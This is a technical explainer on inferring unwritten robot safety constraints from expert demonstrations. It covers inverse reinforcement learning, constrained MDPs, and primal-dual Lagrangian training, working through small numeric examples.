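# Learning safety constraints for robots with inverse reinforcement learning and primal-dual optimisation

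## Rewards, constraints and demonstrations

Robots can learn safety constraints that nobody has written down from demonstrations, which are recordings of an expert doing a task without causing harm. The expert is the person or policy whose safe behaviour the robot is to copy. An algorithm infers from the recordings what the expert was avoiding, then trains the robot to do its own tasks while avoiding the same things. This approach combines two older techniques. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the aims behind behaviour, and primal-dual methods find the best behaviour within given limits.

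A friend who offers to make toast doesn't need to be told not to break the plates. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to explain why such rules are hard to specify for a robot. The rule applies both to making a sandwich and to clearing the table, so it doesn't belong to any single task description. It is also hard to formalise, because "do not break the plates" has no obvious formula, unlike a numerical torque limit on a joint. And the robot's owner easily forgets to state the rule, because a human helper would understand it without being told.

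Many household rules also change with the situation. A robot arm should move differently when holding a cup of water than when holding a dry sponge, and a metal cup that is harmless on a shelf is dangerous in a microwave. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (2026) gives both examples and reports 30 trials of CORE, a system that infers rules from a four-legged robot's camera images and enforces them as boundaries. CORE's failures came from misreading the situation or misplacing the boundary, not from failing to enforce a correct one. This suggests that identifying the right rule can be harder than enforcing it, though 30 trials is a small sample. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) argues that listing the many rarely needed common-sense constraints is infeasible and calls for methods that learn them from data.

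### States, policies and occupancy measures

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of decisions. At each time step the robot is in a state $s$, which includes everything about the scene that affects what happens next, such as where the arm and plates are and what the gripper holds. The robot takes an action $a$, such as a set of motor commands, and moves to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step by how well it serves the task. The states, actions, transition probabilities and reward function make up a Markov decision process (MDP). A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running the policy once from start to finish produces an episode, and the record of its states and actions is a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$.

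Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives step $t$ the weight $\gamma^t$, and training looks for the policy with the largest expected discounted total:

$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

A policy can also be described by where it spends its time. Its occupancy measure is the discounted share of time it spends in each state-action pair:

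$$\mu^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, P^\pi(s_t=s,\, a_t=a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a pair that the robot visits only at the first step has an occupancy of 0.1, and a pair it visits only at the second step has 0.09. The total reward is a weighted sum, $J_r(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a)$, which is linear in $\mu^\pi$ even though it is a complicated function of $\pi$. Dividing $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ by the total occupancy of state $s$ recovers the policy, as *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) explains. The division fails in states the policy never visits, where any choice of action gives the same occupancy measure. An expert's occupancy measure therefore doesn't show what the expert would have done in states it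 never entered.

### Budgets, hard and soft

The simplest way to discourage a robot from breaking things is to subtract points from its reward when it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that this rarely guarantees the robot will avoid breakages. If a collision subtracts 100 points but the shortcut that causes it adds 120, the best policy is to take the shortcut. The penalty may also have the wrong scale, or the robot may estimate future reward poorly in situations it has rarely encountered.

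A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps the two kinds of score apart. It adds to the MDP one or more cost functions $c_i(s,a)$, which score how far each state or action offends against a constraint, and for each a budget $b_i$, the largest expected total cost a policy may run up:

$$\max_\pi \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le b_i \ \text{ for every } i.$$

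No amount of reward buys permission to exceed the budget. (Some authors multiply both totals by $1-\gamma$, so a budget of 25 in one paper can be the same limit as 0.25 in another when $\gamma = 0.99$.)

The budget applies to an average, and an average can hide a disaster. Leave discounting aside and take episodes of 1,000 steps, a cost of 1 for each step spent touching something forbidden, and a budget of 25. A policy that runs 99 clean episodes and spends the whole of the hundredth in forbidden contact has an average cost of 10, comfortably within the limit. A constraint of this kind, which bounds only the expected total cost, is a soft constraint. A hard constraint must hold at every step. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, write it as a probability:

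$$P^\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t) \le 0\big) = 1 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

When costs are never negative, a budget of zero has the same effect, because the average cost can be zero only if the policy never reaches a state-action pair with a positive cost.

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, trained five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on average, so their training simply failed. The result for one of the five algorithms, constrained policy optimisation, on a task called PointGoal1 isolates the problem of high cost in the worst episodes, because its average cost was 19, within budget, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. It also earned a return of only 2.9, while the best algorithms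 earned about 25.

Such variation can be optimal under a soft constraint. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), an agent can either stop or repeat an action that brings one unit of reward and one of damage. If expected damage must not exceed 5, an optimal policy repeats the action with probability 5/6 each time. One episode in six then ends with no damage, and nearly one in six ends with ten units or more. If the limit of 5 instead applies to every episode, the optimal policy causes exactly 5 units of damage each time, for the same expected reward.

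Soft constraints can still bound the chance of an accident if the budget is small. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint and use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in one. With a cost of 1 per unsafe step and no discounting, a budget of 0.01 caps the chance of any violation at one in a hundred, but a budget of 25 is too large to limit it. Discounting weakens the bound, since with $\gamma = 0.99$ a plate broken at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the total cost.

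Even one failure in a hundred may be far too many. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, point out that a robot which makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes daily. *SB-TRPO* (2025) argues on similar grounds for a budget of zero wherever the requirement is "never", since any positive budget adds an arbitrary notion of acceptable risk and needs tuning for each task. A budget of zero is hard to meet. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened the constraints on PointGoal1 in four different ways, the robots' return collapsed towards zero before the worst episodes came within even a budget of 25. Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, state their problem with a hard constraint but train with a very small positive budget, because their learned cost is slightly above zero everywhere and no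 policy could meet a budget of zero.

### From behaviour back to reward

Reinforcement learning produces a policy from a reward function, whereas IRL looks for a reward function under which given demonstrations are optimal. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), identified the main obstacle as degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. For example, if every step earns a constant reward $k$, every endless trajectory has a discounted return of $k/(1-\gamma)$. Every policy is then optimal, including the expert's, so the constant reward does not explain why the expert behaved as it did.

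Two rewards can also differ in a less obvious way and still have the same optimal policies. For any function $\Phi$ of the state, one can add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$. In the discounted sum along a trajectory, the added terms cancel in pairs and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy.

An IRL method therefore needs some principle for choosing among rewards. Ng and Russell suggested the reward that best separates the expert's policy from the alternatives. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the model of the expert instead. Their maximum-entropy model treats the expert as choosing trajectories at random, with probability rising exponentially in their reward. In the notation of later papers,

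$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{\tau'} e^{\beta r(\tau')},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the total reward of a trajectory and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameter $\beta$, which the original paper leaves at 1, sets how reliably the expert picks the best option: at zero the choice is pure chance, and as $\beta$ grows the expert approaches a perfect optimiser. With $\beta = 1$, an expert facing two routes worth 10 and 9 takes the better one 73% of the time. The name comes from the derivation. Many distributions over trajectories reproduce the expert's average behaviour, and this one has the greatest entropy, so it adds no preference that the data do not call for.

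A constant reward now implies that all trajectories are equally likely, and purposeful behaviour contradicts this. The model also allows for imperfect experts, which matters with real data. Ziebart and colleagues fitted it to more than 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On 7,403 trips kept out of training, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's route, compared with 72.4% for the fastest route.

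The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. If a plate might slip, a trajectory reflects luck as well as choice, so Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation that assumes the randomness has little effect on behaviour. Later methods often use causal entropy, which measures the randomness of the expert's actions step by step and excludes the environment's randomness.

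### Which half is missing

Safe robot learning contains several problems with confusingly similar names. They differ in what the designer already knows.

| Problem | Reward | Cost function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained reinforcement learning | known | known | a policy |
| Constrained IRL | inferred from demonstrations | known | a reward function |
| Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) | usually known | inferred from demonstrations | a cost function, and a policy that respects it |

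Kim and colleagues call ICRL inverse constraint learning. Control engineers study a closely related method, constrained inverse optimal control. It checks demonstrations against the KKT conditions, the equations and inequalities that an optimal solution of a constrained problem satisfies under regularity conditions. Zhang and colleagues write that the control approach needs little data but typically requires known equations of motion, while ICRL can do without them but usually needs extensive trial and error, some of which may be unsafe.

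ICRL suits the kitchen robot. Anwar and colleagues observe that most instructions have the form "do this task while not doing these other things", and that the task is often easy to encode. Fixing the reward also removes a source of ambiguity, because many combinations of reward and constraint can explain the same demonstrations. Some researchers learn both anyway. The method in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sorts demonstrations into groups and learns separate reward weights for each group, along with constraints that all the groups share.

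When the reward is known, the reward an expert gives up is evidence of a constraint. Anwar and colleagues give an example with two bridges to a goal. The lower bridge is shorter, but it is occupied by a lion that the robot's simulator leaves out. Suppose the lower route has a reward of 10 and the upper one 9. Under the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$ and no constraint, the probability that an expert takes the upper bridge ten times out of ten is about two in a million. If a constraint closes the lower bridge, the probability is one. If the routes had equal rewards and there were no constraint, it would be about one in a thousand, so the evidence for a constraint grows with the reward the expert gave up.

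ICRL algorithms use this evidence in a nested loop. The outer loop proposes a constraint, often starting with none at all. The inner loop finds the best policy under that constraint with a primal-dual method, which alternates between improving the policy and adjusting a Lagrange multiplier, the weight on the cost. The algorithm then compares the policy's trajectories with the expert's, raises the cost in places where the policy collects reward but the expert did not go, and trains again. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the loop on a grid where the expert takes a detour to the goal. The first policy heads straight for the goal, so the algorithm forbids the cells on that path. The second policy takes another route that the expert did not use, so the algorithm forbids that too, and the process repeats until the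 policy reproduces the detour. The loop can require a lot of computation because each revision may mean training a new policy. Matching the expert also does not identify a unique constraint, because forbidding extra cells that no good route would cross fits the demonstrations equally well. Many methods therefore favour the smallest constraint that accounts for the detour.

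## How primal-dual methods enforce a known constraint

The inner problem of an ICRL algorithm is to find the policy that earns the most reward within the cost budget, treating the current cost function as known. Primal-dual methods solve it by penalising the policy for each unit of cost and adjusting the size of the penalty until the policy stays within the budget.

A robot arm with only two actions shows how the method works and how it goes wrong. At each step the arm either rests, for a reward of 0, or works, for a reward of 2. To keep its motor cool, it may work at most three-quarters of the time on average, so working has a cost of 1, resting has a cost of 0, and the budget is 3/4. (All totals are multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which makes them averages per step.) There is only one state, so a policy is a single number $p$, the probability of working.

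### A linear programme over occupancy measures

Since total reward and total cost are both linear in the occupancy measure, the constrained problem becomes a linear programme when occupancy measures are the unknowns, meaning that its objective and all its constraints are linear:

$$\max_{\mu \ge 0} \; \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a) \le (1-\gamma)\,b_i \ \text{ for every } i,$$

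$$\sum_a \mu(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\nu_0(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,\mu(s,a) \quad \text{for every } s'.$$

Here $\nu_0(s')$ is the probability that an episode starts in state $s'$. The second line, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour call the Bellman flow constraints, requires the share of time spent in a state to equal the share from episodes that start there plus the share from transitions into it. Any non-negative $\mu$ that satisfies these constraints is the occupancy measure of some policy. For the arm, the programme reduces to maximising $2p$ subject to $p \le 3/4$, so the best policy works three-quarters of the time and earns 1.5 per step.

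This best policy is random. An MDP without constraints always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state, but a constrained problem may not. Most of the difficulties of primal-dual training come from this difference.

### The Lagrangian and strong duality

The Lagrangian combines reward and cost in one formula:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - b\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

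The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty per unit of cost, and a problem with several constraints has one multiplier for each. Since the term $\lambda b$ doesn't depend on the policy, the best policy for a fixed $\lambda$ maximises the total of $r - \lambda c$. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem that any standard algorithm can tackle.

The dual function $d(\lambda) = \max_\pi \mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)$ gives the best value of the Lagrangian at each price. It is never lower than the best reward available within the budget, because a policy that underspends has a negative $J_c - b$ and the formula credits it for the difference. The dual problem is to find the price at which $d$ is lowest. For the arm, $\mathcal{L} = 2p - \lambda(p - 3/4)$. The best response is to work all the time when $\lambda$ is below 2 and to rest all the time when it is above 2, so

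$$d(\lambda) = \begin{cases} 2 - \lambda/4 & \lambda \le 2,\\ 3\lambda/4 & \lambda \ge 2.\end{cases}$$

The lowest value is 1.5, at $\lambda = 2$, and the best permitted policy also earns 1.5. The difference between the two problems' values is called the duality gap, and when it is zero, as it is here, strong duality holds.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning in general, provided that rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. Slater's condition requires some policy that stays strictly below every budget, which the arm can do by resting. The proof considers the best achievable reward as a function of the budget. For any two budgets, the average of the best policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy, whose reward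 and cost are the averages of the originals. The best reward at the midpoint budget is therefore at least the average of the two best rewards, so the function is concave, and a known theorem connects concavity to strong duality. The slope of this function at the actual budget is the best multiplier. For the arm, the function is $2b$, so one more unit of budget adds two units of reward.

The slack, or how far below the budget a policy can get, also matters. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin et al., 2026) bounds the optimal multiplier by a quantity inversely proportional to the slack. If costs are never negative, a hard constraint written as a budget of zero leaves no slack, so the bound becomes infinite.

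Strong duality can also fail when the robot's dynamics are uncertain. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a small example where a transition probability may lie anywhere in a range. The duality gap is positive in this example and disappears when the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants a constraint to hold despite differences between a simulator and a physical robot therefore can't assume that the zero-gap theorem applies.

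### What survives when the policy is a neural network

The theorem covers all possible policies, but a robot's policy is usually a neural network with finitely many parameters. Paternain and colleagues assume the network can imitate any policy to within an error $\epsilon$, measured as the total difference in action probabilities in the worst state. Errors build up over an episode, but discounting limits them, so the occupancy measures of the original policy and its imitation differ by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 0.001 in each state can grow to 0.1. The value of the dual problem falls short of the true optimum by an amount proportional to $\epsilon$. This gap is larger when the multiplier is large or $\gamma$ is close to 1.

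In a simulated test, an agent could reach its goal over either of two bridges and had to avoid the unsafe one with 99% probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when the algorithm found the exact best policy for each value of the multiplier, the weight on the safety constraint. The gap shrank more slowly when the algorithm took only one policy-gradient step per multiplier update. Grouping grid cells so that the policy had to treat them alike widened the gap, and with very coarse groups the agent never learned the task.

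Two assumptions limit how far this result applies to robots. The first is that the learning algorithm gets close to the best policy for every multiplier, which nobody can guarantee for a large network. The second is that the network can represent any distribution over actions, but Paternain and colleagues concede that most networks in use output only a mean and perhaps a variance. Their guarantee also covers only the value of the dual function, not whether the trained policy meets the constraint. In the arm example, the dual function has exactly the right value at a multiplier of 2, yet working all the time is one of the best policies at that multiplier and exceeds the budget by a third.

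### Raising and lowering the price

The basic algorithm repeats four steps, usually from a multiplier of zero:

1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Improve the policy on the penalised reward $r - \lambda c$.
3. Estimate the policy's expected total cost $J_c$.
4. Raise the multiplier if the cost exceeds the budget, lower it if the cost is below, and never let it fall below zero: $\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - b)\}$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

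Many implementations also add an entropy bonus to the reward, which favours policies that keep some randomness in their actions. The best response at a given price then has a closed form, which Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, derive for the general case: the probability of an action rises exponentially with its long-run penalised value. With an entropy weight of 1, the arm works with probability

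$$p(\lambda) = \frac{e^{2-\lambda}}{1+e^{2-\lambda}}.$$

At a price of zero this is 88%, which is too much. With a step size of 4, the algorithm proceeds as follows.

| Update | Multiplier | Share of time working | Excess over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.1% | 13.1 points |
| 1 | 0.52 | 81.4% | 6.4 points |
| 2 | 0.78 | 77.2% | 2.2 points |
| 3 | 0.87 | 75.6% | 0.6 points |
| 4 | 0.89 | 75.2% | 0.2 points |

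The share reaches 3/4 when $e^{2-\lambda} = 3$, so the multiplier tends to $2 - \ln 3$, or about 0.90. If the budget were zero, the multiplier would rise forever, because $p(\lambda)$ is positive for every finite $\lambda$.

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, adapted this scheme to deep reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, RCPO, trains a critic, a policy and the multiplier at different speeds. The critic, a network that estimates future penalised reward, learns fastest. The policy learns more slowly, and the multiplier changes slowest, so it barely moves while the policy settles. The critic needs a discounted cost to learn from, but the multiplier responds to the actual constraint, which can be something else, such as average torque over an episode. Tessler and colleagues proved that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit if every local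 minimum of the discounted cost also respects the limit, but they did not prove that this policy earns the most reward.

Reward Constrained Policy Optimization compares its method, RCPO, with fixed penalties on six simulated robots whose average torque had to stay below 25%. No single fixed penalty worked for all six. A weight of 0.1 was too weak for the swimming robot, which used 32.8% torque, but strong enough to cut the reward of a running robot called HalfCheetah from 2,990 to about zero. RCPO kept the swimmer at 24% with most of its reward, and HalfCheetah earned 1,547. But RCPO finished slightly above the limit on three of the six robots, at up to 26.7%. On Walker2d, a two-legged robot, training with no penalty gave 24.6% torque and a reward of 3,364, while RCPO gave 25.2% and 592. Adjusting the penalty automatically avoids a search over fixed weights, but it can still exceed the limit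 and lose much of the reward.

### Why the last policy can be wrong

Without the entropy bonus, the arm's best response is either to work all the time or to rest all the time. Suppose the step size is still 4 and ties are broken in favour of working. At multipliers of 0, 1 and 2 the arm works all the time, and each update raises the multiplier by 1. At 3 it rests all the time, the multiplier drops back to 0, and the cycle repeats. Averaged over a cycle, the arm works exactly three-quarters of the time, but no single policy in the cycle does. A smaller step size doesn't stop the switching. With a step of 0.4, the multiplier ends up moving only between 1.8 and 2.1, but the policy still alternates between constant work and constant rest.

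*ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes between average-iterate convergence, in which the average of all the occupancy measures produced in training approaches the solution, and last-iterate convergence, in which the current policy does. Standard primal-dual methods guarantee only average-iterate convergence. In one of the paper's tests, a simulated walker had to keep its height below a limit, and single training runs swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. The plots looked stable only because they averaged several runs.

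The average policy is hard to use. One option is to store every policy from training and draw one at random before each episode. As Lu and colleagues note, this takes a lot of memory and meets the budget only on average over the draw, so the arm would work without pause in three episodes out of four. Averaging the networks' parameters does not generally give the average policy, because a network's output is not linear in its parameters. Moskovitz and colleagues tried it on a two-state problem where the agent could take the rewarding action at most half the time, and the averaged network did not converge.

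Fixing the multiplier at its best value, which is 2 in this example, doesn't work either. Working and resting then both have a penalised reward of zero, so every policy is optimal, including those that break the limit. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, in general, the solutions of the constrained problem are always among the policies that are optimal for the best multiplier, but the two sets are guaranteed to be the same only if the objective includes a strictly convex regulariser, such as an entropy bonus.

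### Damping the oscillation

In practice a policy changes gradually and doesn't jump to its best response. Suppose the arm's $p$ follows the gradient of the Lagrangian while the multiplier follows the excess cost at a rate $\alpha$:

$$\dot p = 2 - \lambda, \qquad \dot\lambda = \alpha\,(p - \tfrac34) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \ddot p + \alpha\,(p - \tfrac34) = 0.$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction, so the share of time spent working swings around 3/4 indefinitely. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost exceeds the limit, so it peaks when the cost has returned to the limit, and its high value then pushes the cost too low. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, found the same quarter-cycle lag between cost and multiplier when they trained a simulated four-legged robot. They recognised it as typical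 of a badly tuned integral controller, which reacts only to accumulated error.

The main remedies add friction, which is a term proportional to $\dot p$. An entropy bonus of weight $\tau$ contributes friction of $16\tau/3$ near the arm's solution. Stooke and colleagues add it through the multiplier, with the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) rule that engineers use in thermostats and motors:

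$$\lambda = \max\{0,\; K_P\,\Delta + K_I\,I + K_D\,\partial\}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current excess cost, $I$ is its running total (never below zero) and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. With $K_P = K_D = 0$, the rule is the ordinary multiplier update. The proportional term adds damping, and the derivative term raises the multiplier while cost is still rising towards the budget.

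Over a wide range of $K_I$, adding the proportional term reduced total violations during training on four tasks from Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation problems. Raising $K_I$ alone also removed the oscillation, but the Lagrange multiplier then jumped between extremes and the robot earned less reward. Stooke and colleagues also found that multiplying all rewards by ten changes how training proceeds, because the correct multiplier is then ten times larger. They corrected for this by rescaling the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient. The same rescaling may be useful in ICRL, where the scale of the learned cost can change from one round to the next.

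An older remedy, the augmented Lagrangian, adds a penalty on the square of the violation. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, showed that this method is closely equivalent to proportional-integral (PI) control. The two methods produce the same sequence of solutions when the constraint is an equality, and converge to the same set of points when it is an inequality, as a budget is. This result gave PI control convergence guarantees near a solution, which it had lacked. A larger proportional term damps the oscillation more but can make the optimisation badly conditioned, and so slow. The equivalence requires one gradient step on the policy per multiplier update, and fails if the inner loop trains the policy to completion, as the arm example shows. Without entropy, the arm's finished policy is all or nothing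 at any multiplier other than 2, whatever controller sets the multiplier.

ReLOAD, a method by Moskovitz and colleagues, applies optimistic updates to both the policy and the multiplier, replacing the current gradient with twice the current gradient minus the previous one. If the excess cost is shrinking, the multiplier therefore rises less than it otherwise would. On five simulated control tasks chosen because standard methods oscillate on them, ReLOAD scored higher than PID control and a fixed multiplier. The height-limited walker learned to move forward on its knees. The convergence proof covers occupancy measures but not neural networks.

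ReLOAD also proves that optimism on only one side is not always enough for convergence. This is compatible with the results of Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, who apply optimism to the multiplier alone, because the algorithms differ. In ReLOAD's setting, the policy and multiplier update simultaneously, and the size of the optimistic correction is tied to the step size. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien update the multiplier first, then update the policy using the new multiplier, and they choose the size of the correction separately. On the standard test problem $\min_x \max_y xy$, optimism on one side leaves simultaneous updates cycling, but the same correction makes alternating updates converge for small enough steps.

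Entropy has the best-developed theory. It makes the best response unique, so the dual function has a well-defined gradient and the final policy can be trusted. Lu and colleagues prove last-iterate convergence for an algorithm that alternates one policy update with one multiplier update. After a good initialisation, reaching an error of $\epsilon$ takes on the order of $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ policy updates, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many. With many policy updates per multiplier update, the exponent approaches $-2$, and halving the error takes about four times as many. These rates apply to policies stored as tables, and to a simple parametric family if its features are expressive enough. However, entropy changes the problem. If the arm could work 95% of the time, an entropy weight of 1 would reduce that to 88%. A smaller weight reduces this bias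 but also damps the updates less, so the multiplier has to take smaller steps. The arm's updates settle only for step sizes below about 10.7 at a weight of 1, and below about 1.1 at a weight of 0.1.

*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates the disturbances pushing cost away from its limit and compensates for them. PID control is a special case of this method, which the paper tests only in simulation. Other methods give each state its own multiplier, which suits constraints that must hold in every state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this makes oscillation worse when a neural network supplies the multipliers, partly because the network can assign large multipliers to safe states near a hazard. To counter this, the paper uses an augmented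 Lagrangian and trains the network towards calculated target multipliers.

### Why violations occur during training

The run in the arm's table does not oscillate, but every policy in it exceeds the budget because the multiplier is a running total of past violations. Each update adds the excess times the step size $\eta$, so a multiplier that starts at zero can reach 0.90 only after the excesses have added up to $0.90/\eta$. That sum is 0.225 with a step size of 4 and 0.90 with a step size of 1. Stooke and colleagues point out that the convergence proofs for methods such as RCPO make this worse by requiring the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of the opposite error, in which a multiplier that reacts too strongly makes the policy overcautious.

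Starting with a high multiplier avoids this build-up. If the arm starts at $\lambda = 2$, it works 50%, 73.1% and then 74.6% of the time, approaching the limit from below. This sacrifices some reward early on and requires knowing a multiplier that is high enough. It also can't prevent accidents by an untrained network, which hasn't yet learned which actions are unsafe.

The usual total of constraint violations lets safe episodes cancel unsafe ones. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) distinguishes this from a total that counts only the excesses. In the arm's cycle without entropy, three policies each exceed the budget by 1/4 and the fourth falls 3/4 below it. The first total therefore returns to zero after every cycle, while the second grows by 3/4 per cycle. The second total is the relevant one for a robot, because a safe episode does not repair a plate broken in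 an earlier one.

Theoretical bounds on that stricter total have improved quickly. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) proves that violations grow no faster than about $K^{0.93}$ over $K$ episodes, so ten times as much training may bring up to 8.5 times as many violations. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (2026) tightens the budget by a safety margin that shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$, which keeps the total constant apart from logarithmic factors. After a million episodes the margin is still about a tenth of its initial size, and the policy earns less reward throughout training because of it. The bound holds only once the number of episodes is large enough, so it does not rule out violations early in training, when a physical robot has learned the least about what it can break.

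## Learning the reward when the constraints are known

Engineers at a factory may know exactly how hot a motor can safely get but have no formula for what the best operator is trying to achieve. Constrained IRL infers the reward in this situation. The kitchen robot faces the reverse problem, but much of the same mathematics applies because an inferred reward is also a Lagrange multiplier.

### The reward as a multiplier

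Suppose a robot has no reward function and only has to reproduce the expert's occupancy measure $\mu^E$. As an optimisation problem, this reads

$$\min_{\mu} \; f(\mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(s,a) = \mu^E(s,a) \ \text{ for every } s,a,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all occupancy measures and $f$ is a convex regulariser, such as negative entropy. The problem looks trivial, since only $\mu^E$ itself satisfies the constraints. What matters is the multipliers. There is one for each state-action pair, and because the constraints are equalities, a multiplier can be positive or negative. Writing them as $r(s,a)$ and flipping the sign of the Lagrangian gives the dual problem:

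$$\min_{r} \; \max_{\mu} \; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big(\mu(s,a) - \mu^E(s,a)\big) - f(\mu).$$

The inner maximisation is ordinary reinforcement learning with $r$ as the reward, plus an entropy bonus, so the Lagrange multiplier on the constraint of matching the expert acts as a reward. Ho and Ermon (2016) describe IRL this way in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They say that older algorithms such as maximum-entropy IRL perform dual ascent, which solves the primal problem with the multipliers fixed and then updates them. Dual ascent works well when the primal problem takes little compute to solve, but here each round requires a full run of reinforcement learning.

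The same formula also measures the expert's regret, which is the best score any policy can achieve under a given reward (the inner maximum) minus the expert's own score. This regret is zero exactly when the expert is optimal, so the outer minimisation searches for a reward that makes the expert optimal. If none of the rewards the designer allows makes the expert optimal, the minimisation returns the one with the least regret.

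The order of the two steps can be swapped. The objective is linear in $r$ and concave in $\mu$, and the set of occupancy measures is convex, closed and bounded, so Sion's min-max theorem applies for any convex class of rewards $\mathcal{R}$. After the swap, the robot chooses its policy first, and an adversary then picks the reward in $\mathcal{R}$ that makes the robot look worst beside the expert:

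$$\min_{\mu}\;\Big[\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big(\mu^E(s,a)-\mu(s,a)\big) + f(\mu)\Big].$$

The inner maximum now measures the distance between robot and expert, and the choice of $\mathcal{R}$ determines which distance. If the adversary may use any function, the slightest mismatch makes the distance infinite. A common restriction is $r(s,a) = \sum_j w_j\,\phi_j(s,a)$, where the designer chooses the features $\phi_j$, such as the gripper's distance from a shelf, and the absolute values of the weights $w_j$ sum to at most one. The distance is then the largest difference between robot and expert in the average of any single feature. This restriction helps when data is limited, because a few hundred demonstrations can give far better estimates of ten averages than of a probability for every state and action.

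The arm from the previous section shows how the reward adjusts. The expert works three-quarters of the time, and the entropy weight is 1. Only the reward gap between working and resting affects behaviour, and this gap starts at zero. The robot then works half the time, less than the expert, so the update raises the gap. With a step size of 4, the gap rises to 1, then 1.08, then 1.09, and settles at $\ln 3$, or about 1.10, where the robot works as often as the expert.

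### Adding the budgets

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend this problem to experts who act under known constraints. They restrict the inner maximisation to policies within the budgets, then price the budgets in the usual way. With totals averaged per step, as for the arm, the full problem is

$$\min_{r\in\mathcal{R},\;\lambda\ge 0}\;\max_{\mu}\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\big(\mu(s,a)-\mu^E(s,a)\big) - f(\mu) + \sum_i \lambda_i\Big(b_i - \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,c_i(s,a)\Big).$$

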